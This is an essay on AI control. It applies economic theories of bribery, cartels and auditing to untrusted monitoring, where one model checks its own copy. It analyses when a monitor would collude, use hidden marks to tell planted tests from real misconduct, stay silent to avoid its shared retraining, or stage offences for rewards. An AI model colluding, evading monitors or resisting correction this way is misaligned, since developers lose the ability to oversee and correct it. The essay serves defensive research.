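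In *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers* (1974), Becker and Stigler proposed that one way to keep enforcers honest is to pay them more than they could earn elsewhere and check their work, so that a corrupt officer risks losing a valuable job. If the job is worth 40 more to an officer than the next best one, the officer should refuse a bribe worth 10 when the chance of getting caught is above 25%. If that chance is only 5%, the job has to be worth more than 200 above the next best one. For an AI monitor, the penalty for missing a planted test replaces the loss of the job, and planting more tests raises the chance of getting caught.

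The other way to prevent bribery is to let whoever proves a violation collect the fine. An offender facing a fine of 10 will pay at most 10 to escape it, so no bribe can exceed the enforcer's reward. An enforcer who loses a case must pay the defendant's legal costs, which discourages false accusations. *The Private Enforcement of Law*, a reply to Becker and Stigler, argued that private enforcers are clearly preferable to public ones in fewer areas than the two had believed.

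### A supervisor who can make side deals

In *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, the working paper behind a 1986 article, Tirole (1985) studied organizations with three levels. A principal owns the organization, an agent does the work, and a supervisor watches the agent. In untrusted monitoring, the developer is the principal, the policy is the agent, and the monitor is the supervisor.

In one example, a worker makes parts and an engineer checks a sample of them for faults. The owner can't judge the parts but would like to pay the worker less when many are faulty. If the worker and engineer can't make side deals, the owner only has to pay the engineer a fixed wage, because the engineer gains nothing by lying. If they can, the worker would rather give the engineer something than lose pay, so the engineer reports few faults. In this example, the engineer becomes so useless that the owner wouldn't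 hire one. Side deals rarely involve money. Workers can keep a foreman's shop free of strikes and complaints, and Tirole includes even affection and respect among the things exchanged in such deals.

Faure-Grimaud, Laffont and Martimort (2003), in *Collusion, Delegation and Supervision with Soft Information*, note that most of the models that followed Tirole's assume some cost of arranging a secret deal. This cost helps the principal, because a reward for evidence only has to match the largest bribe the agent can deliver. Suppose the evidence would cost the worker 10, and half of any bribe is lost in transfer, perhaps because favours are worth less to the engineer than they cost the worker. The worker will give up at most 10, so the engineer receives at most 5, and a reward of 5 is enough.

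A monitor that shares the policy's goal needs no bribe because it benefits directly when the misconduct succeeds. No value is lost in a transfer between them, so if the monitor values success as much as the policy does, the reward for reporting has to be 10 instead of 5. Measures that make side payments harder, such as cutting off messages to the monitor, don't lower the required reward, and the developer has no fine or wage from which to estimate it. In Tirole's model, the principal can outbid a bribe for the supervisor's silence because the supervisor cares only about income.

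### Evidence that nobody can check

A reward for evidence works only if the developer can verify the evidence. A monitor that finds a bug can sometimes submit a test that the code fails, and anyone can run the test. But if the monitor reports that a change looks deliberate, the developer may have no way to check. Rewarding such reports would encourage the monitor to flag every change, but withholding the reward would remove its incentive to report suspicious ones.

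Faure-Grimaud and colleagues found that a supervisor with unverifiable, or "soft", information about an agent's costs is still useful to the principal as long as that information is imperfect. Supervision becomes worthless if the supervisor knows the costs exactly, because the supervisor and agent then in effect merge, or if it knows nothing about them. The best level of knowledge is therefore in between.

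The supervisor's ignorance helps because it makes some side deals fail. In a simplified case, a false report is worth either 10 or 4 to the agent, with equal probability, and only the agent knows which. The supervisor names a price once. The agent would always accept a price of 4 but would accept 10 only half the time. Asking for 10 therefore earns the supervisor 5 on average, so the supervisor asks for 10. Half of the deals then fail, and in those cases the supervisor has no reason to lie. A supervisor who knew the value would charge exactly that amount and always reach a deal.

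A copy of the policy already knows it unusually well, which puts the copy near the useless end of this range. A developer could reduce what the copies know about each other by hiding parts of each one's prompt from the other, and the simulations of partly transparent programs also suggest that this can prevent cooperation. But the supervisor in this model is bargaining over a price, and copies with the same goal have no price to disagree about. Hiding information would therefore have to keep them from recognising the opportunity to collude at all.

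### Contracts that make two clouds betray each other

In *Betrayal, Distrust, and Rationality* (2017), Dong, Wang and colleagues designed contracts for a customer who pays cloud companies to run a computation but can't check the answer. Cryptographic proofs of correctness typically take a thousand to a billion times as much computing as the task itself. Having two clouds run the same task and comparing their answers takes less computing, but the clouds might agree to skip the work and return the same wrong answer.

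The first contract makes each cloud pay a deposit. If the clouds' answers match, the customer pays both and returns their deposits. If the answers differ, a trusted referee repeats the computation, and an honest cloud receives the cheater's deposit minus the referee's fee. Suppose the customer pays 10 per cloud, the computation costs a cloud 6, the deposit is 40 and the referee charges 25. An honest cloud with a cheating partner gets 10 − 6 + 40 − 25 = 19. Each cell lists cloud A's payoff, then cloud B's.

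| | B does the work | B sends the agreed wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| **A does the work** | 4, 4 | 19, −40 |
| **A sends the agreed wrong answer** | −40, 19 | 10, 10 |

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Both clouds would prefer to cheat and get 10 each, but each does better by working, no matter what the other does. In general, the deposit has to exceed the cost of the computation plus the referee's fee, here 31.

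The clouds can undo the dilemma by making a contract of their own. One of them, the ringleader, pays the other a bribe, and both pay a second deposit that either one loses by breaking the agreement. They can put this agreement into a smart contract, a program on a cryptocurrency network that makes the payments automatically, so neither has to trust the other. With a bribe of 2 and a second deposit of 60, the payoffs become:

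| | B does the work | B sends the agreed wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Ringleader A does the work** | 4, 4 | −43, 22 |
| **Ringleader A sends the agreed wrong answer** | 20, −41 | 8, 12 |

Cheating is now the better choice for each cloud, whatever the other does. The customer could raise the original deposit, but the clouds could then raise theirs.

The customer counters with a third contract, which rewards betrayal. The first cloud to report the plot gets immunity and a reward. It signs the secret agreement and sends the agreed wrong answer, so it keeps its second deposit, but it also privately gives the customer the right answer. With these numbers, cloud B gets 21 by reporting, compared with 12 by colluding, and the ringleader loses 42. A ringleader that foresees this never proposes the plot, because it can earn 4 by working honestly. A cloud that reports a nonexistent plot loses the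 referee's fee of 25.

Dong and colleagues prove that, under their contracts, both clouds working honestly is the only equilibrium in which every move makes sense at the point where a cloud makes it. The proof assumes that each cloud decides for itself and maximises its own profit in a single encounter. The researchers also ran the contracts on the Ethereum network for less than $1 each. This showed that the contracts can operate, but not how real companies would respond to them.

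### When the clouds are copies

The secret agreement is meant to stop one cloud from cheating while the other works. Copies that decide alike may not need it, because two exact copies with the same instructions can't make different choices. A copy that accepts this compares a payoff of 10 if both cheat with 4 if both work.

The copies don't have to be identical. Suppose both are cheating and one considers switching to honest work. It gets 4 if its partner switches too and 19 otherwise. Under the similarity rule that Kundu and colleagues used, mutual cheating is stable if the chance of a joint switch is at least 60%. Mutual honest work is stable up to 88%, and above that only cheating is stable. Unlike the secret contract, similarity leaves no evidence for an informer to hand over.

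Unlike the two clouds, copies may also be unable to talk to each other. To collude, they have to send the same wrong answer, and many tasks have no obvious one. If their answers differ, both lose their deposits. A pair that matches with probability m gets 10m − 40(1 − m) each on average, which beats the 4 from honest work only if m is above 88%.

As in the oversight game, the effect of rewarding betrayal depends on when a copy decides. A copy that chooses one plan for both roles in advance should plan to stay silent. Colluding and staying silent gives it 8 as the ringleader and 12 as the follower, an average of 10, while colluding and then reporting gives it −42 and 21, an average of −10.5. But a follower that decides only after the ringleader has committed itself gets 21 instead of 12 by reporting. A selfish monitor reading finished code is in that follower's position, so the reward should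 still work on it.

Dong and colleagues also had to make the customer's promise believable, so the customer pays the informer's compensation and reward (65 in this example) into the contract in advance. A developer who promised a model a reward would need some substitute for this advance payment, because the model has little way to check that the offer is real and not part of another test.

### Auditors that stop looking

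Agarwal, Lin and colleagues applied the economics of enforcement to training in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026). In their game, a solver may give a misleading answer, and an auditor decides whether to send the answer for a costly check. They treat the rewards as training signals and don't assume that either model consciously pursues them.

Let K be the auditor's reward for catching a bad answer, F its penalty for a false alarm and A its cost of auditing. Let G be the solver's gain from misbehaving and P what it loses when an audit exposes it. If the auditor always audited, the solver would behave, and auditing would become a waste. If the auditor never audited, the solver would misbehave. The only equilibrium is therefore mixed, with each side choosing at random at a rate that leaves the other indifferent:

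solver behaves with probability (K − A) / (K + F)

auditor audits with probability G / P.

With K = 10, F = 5, A = 1, G = 2 and P = 10, the solver behaves 60% of the time and the auditor audits 20% of the time. Doubling the solver's penalty to 20 doesn't change how often it behaves, because the auditor responds by auditing only 10% of the time. The share of answers that are bad and unaudited rises from 32% to 36%. Raising the auditor's reward to 30 works better, because the solver then behaves 83% of the time.

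Economists had known about this paradox of penalties for decades. Agarwal and colleagues note that in laboratory experiments with people, harsher punishment reduced inspection but deterred offenders more than the equilibrium predicts. Learning systems may also circle a mixed equilibrium without settling on it, so the paper proposes changing the rewards during training according to how the pair behaves.

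To test this, the researchers trained two copies of a small coding model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, one as a solver and the other as an auditor. The solver wrote a program or declined to answer. The auditor wrote a single test that the program should fail if it had a bug, or declined. An automatic controller chose among eight sets of rewards. The share of all attempts in which the solver submitted a wrong program fell from 61.9% to 28.6%. Three comparison methods ended between 59.8% and 62.2%, so the final share was 52% lower than the best of them.

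The solver achieved much of this by learning to decline problems. When the researchers forced it to attempt the ones it had declined, 86% of its programs failed, compared with 58% over all problems, so it tended to decline problems it was more likely to fail. On 400 problems from another collection, it submitted wrong programs 57% of the time, compared with 84% for a pair trained with fixed rewards, but it also solved fewer problems overall. Each main result comes from a single training run.

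In one of the failures, which used a fixed set of rewards, the solver improved until the auditor had little incentive to keep checking. At one point in training, the auditor skipped testing 99.7% of the time. A developer who saw only that the auditor rarely tested might suspect collusion.

Agarwal and colleagues mention collusion as a danger but didn't test for it, and they state that their additional experiments don't establish robustness to it. The two models had separate rewards, and the auditor gained nothing when the solver got away with misbehaving. If each bad answer that got through were worth v to the auditor, a catch would be worth only K − v, and the solver would behave with probability (K − v − A) / (K − v + F). With the first set of numbers, a v of 5 lowers good behavior from 60% to 40%, and at a v of 9 or more the auditor never audits. As with Tirole's supervisor, the auditor's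 reward has to outweigh what it would gain by staying silent.

### Reviewing a random share of what the monitor passes

The same paper proposes, but doesn't test, a protocol for finding out what an auditor misses. A judge, such as a person, reviews every answer the auditor flags and a random sample of the rest. The draw happens only after the auditor gives its verdict, and neither model can see the draw.

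In the reporting game, the share of passed actions that the judge reviews replaces q, the probability that a suspicious action is a planted test. With the original payoffs, the monitor stays silent unless the judge reviews at least 45% of the actions the monitor passes. Raising the penalty for an exposed miss from 10 to 190 lowers this threshold to 4.5%.

Random review has an important advantage over planted tests when the monitor is a copy of the model it watches. The monitor can use a hidden mark to tell real misconduct from a planted test, but not to predict whether the judge will later review it. The disadvantage is that the judge has to recognise the misconduct, and a developer with many judges that capable would hardly need the monitor.

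Planted tests also have a precedent in economics. Agarwal and colleagues cite a 2012 model by David Rahman, in which an organization keeps a monitor honest by occasionally arranging violations for it to find.

### Origins, tests and costs

The table traces the main measures. "Support" covers proofs and simulations as well as experiments.

| Measure | Origin | Support | Main cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
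| Paying for reports | Economics: Becker and Stigler, Tirole | Dong and colleagues prove that it deters selfish clouds | Invites false reports; the developer doesn't know what silence is worth to the monitor |
| Planted tests | Economics and early AI control theory | The reporting game, on paper | Tests have to resemble real misconduct, including any secret mark |
| Hidden random review | Theory of auditing, adapted by Agarwal and colleagues | Partial analysis; no experiment | Needs a capable judge that the developer trusts |
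| A monitor from another model family | Drexler's argument for diversity | Pricing experiments by Keppo and colleagues, with mixed results | The other model may be a worse reviewer, and may still reason alike |
| Limiting what the models know of each other | Game theory | Simulations with eight simple programs by Duclaux and colleagues | A monitor with less context may miss more; no protection if a shared goal makes collusion stable |
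| Rewording messages | Cryptographers' work on wardens who alter letters | Proofs about messages hidden without a shared key | Can change the meaning; leaves signals in the substance of the work |
| Judging in a fresh context | Experiments on self-attribution bias | Khullar and colleagues' ten models ranked patches better | Extra computing; doesn't stop a monitor that recognises its copy's work |
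| Removing the cause and clearing memory | Economics, then experiments on persistent collusion | Cahyono's pairs stopped colluding when both changes were made | Agents lose useful experience; the developer has to identify the cause |

Judging in a fresh context is the only countermeasure that clearly came from experiments on language models, and it corrects leniency, not collusion. Most of the others came from theory and are supported by proofs or by experiments on something other than oversight. None of the experiments in the table gave a monitor a hidden goal and then tested whether the countermeasure made the monitor report.

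Theory and experiment agree fairly well on clearing memory. Tirole argued that secret agreements are easier to enforce in long relationships, and gave this as a reason why organizations move managers between jobs, hire outside consultants and keep journal reviewers anonymous. Short relationships remove the agents' means of enforcing a deal but not their reason for making one, which fits Cahyono's finding that wiping all memory ended collusion only when the reward for it had also stopped.

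The evidence for using a different model family is harder to interpret. The pricing experiments and Za and colleagues' results both suggest that a different model helps only if it reasons differently, and knowing which company made a model isn't enough to tell whether it does.

Some of these measures also interfere with each other. A fresh context removes the record of earlier dealings, but it may remove facts that the monitor needs to recognise misconduct. A developer who hides a monitor's instructions from the policy has to hide the planted tests at least as well. Otherwise, the policy will learn which of its own actions the monitor can safely ignore.

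### Checking the list against human cartels

*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) groups the methods people use against cartels into five kinds and suggests AI versions of each: sanctions, leniency for those who confess, monitoring, market design and governance. The paper is conceptual and reports no new experiments, but its five categories are useful for finding gaps in the list of countermeasures.

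Planted tests and random review belong under monitoring, and rewards for reports belong under leniency. Differences between models, limits on information and rewording resemble market design, since they change the setting in which agents interact. The table mostly omits the other two of the five kinds, governance and sanctions on the policy itself. Such sanctions include taking away the policy's tools or removing it from important work. Governance at a developer would include giving control of the alarm threshold to a team other than the one that tunes the policy for performance. Idowu and colleagues also suggest rotating the overseeing models, for the same reason that regulators rotate staff who may grow too close to an industry.

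In one simulation offered as evidence for sanctions, pricing programs learned to collude, and collusion fell almost to zero as the penalty for charging above the average price increased. That penalty depends on prices that anyone can see, but a developer can punish hidden misconduct only after a monitor or judge has found it. Sanctions also depend on each agent having a stable identity. Idowu and colleagues point out that a developer can easily copy or slightly modify an agent, which makes it unclear who should be punished.

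The identity problem especially weakens leniency when the monitor is a copy of the model it watches. MAN revealed a European cartel of truck makers and avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion, while the other companies paid. MAN could benefit because it was a separate company. If a monitor reports real misconduct by its copy, the developer learns that the model they share is scheming, and will probably retrain or retire both. The developer can't easily give immunity to one copy and punish the other, because they have the same weights.

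The prospect of retraining can outweigh the reward for reporting. Suppose retraining after exposing real misconduct lowers the monitor's payoff by 10, while reporting a planted test has no such penalty. With v = 10, c = 10 and r = 1, the monitor would stay silent unless the probability of a test was above about 63%, up from 45% without the penalty. A monitor from a different model family wouldn't have this reason to stay silent, which is an argument for diversity regardless of how the two models reason. A developer could also promise to preserve a copy that reports, but this would work only if the copy had some reason to believe the promise.

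Another warning from the mapping is that agents might take turns colluding and reporting to collect rewards. The contracts by Dong and colleagues guard against this by making the cheater's losses exceed the informer's gains. In the earlier example, the two clouds lose 21 in total if a plot is reported, whereas they earn 8 from honest work. A developer who rewards reports needs a similar margin. If the policy loses 10 when its misconduct is exposed and the monitor earns 15 for reporting it, two copies that care about their combined reward would gain 5 each time they staged an offence. The reward has to be more than silence is worth to the monitor but less than the policy loses from exposure. If silence is worth more to the monitor than the policy loses from exposure, no reward can meet both conditions.
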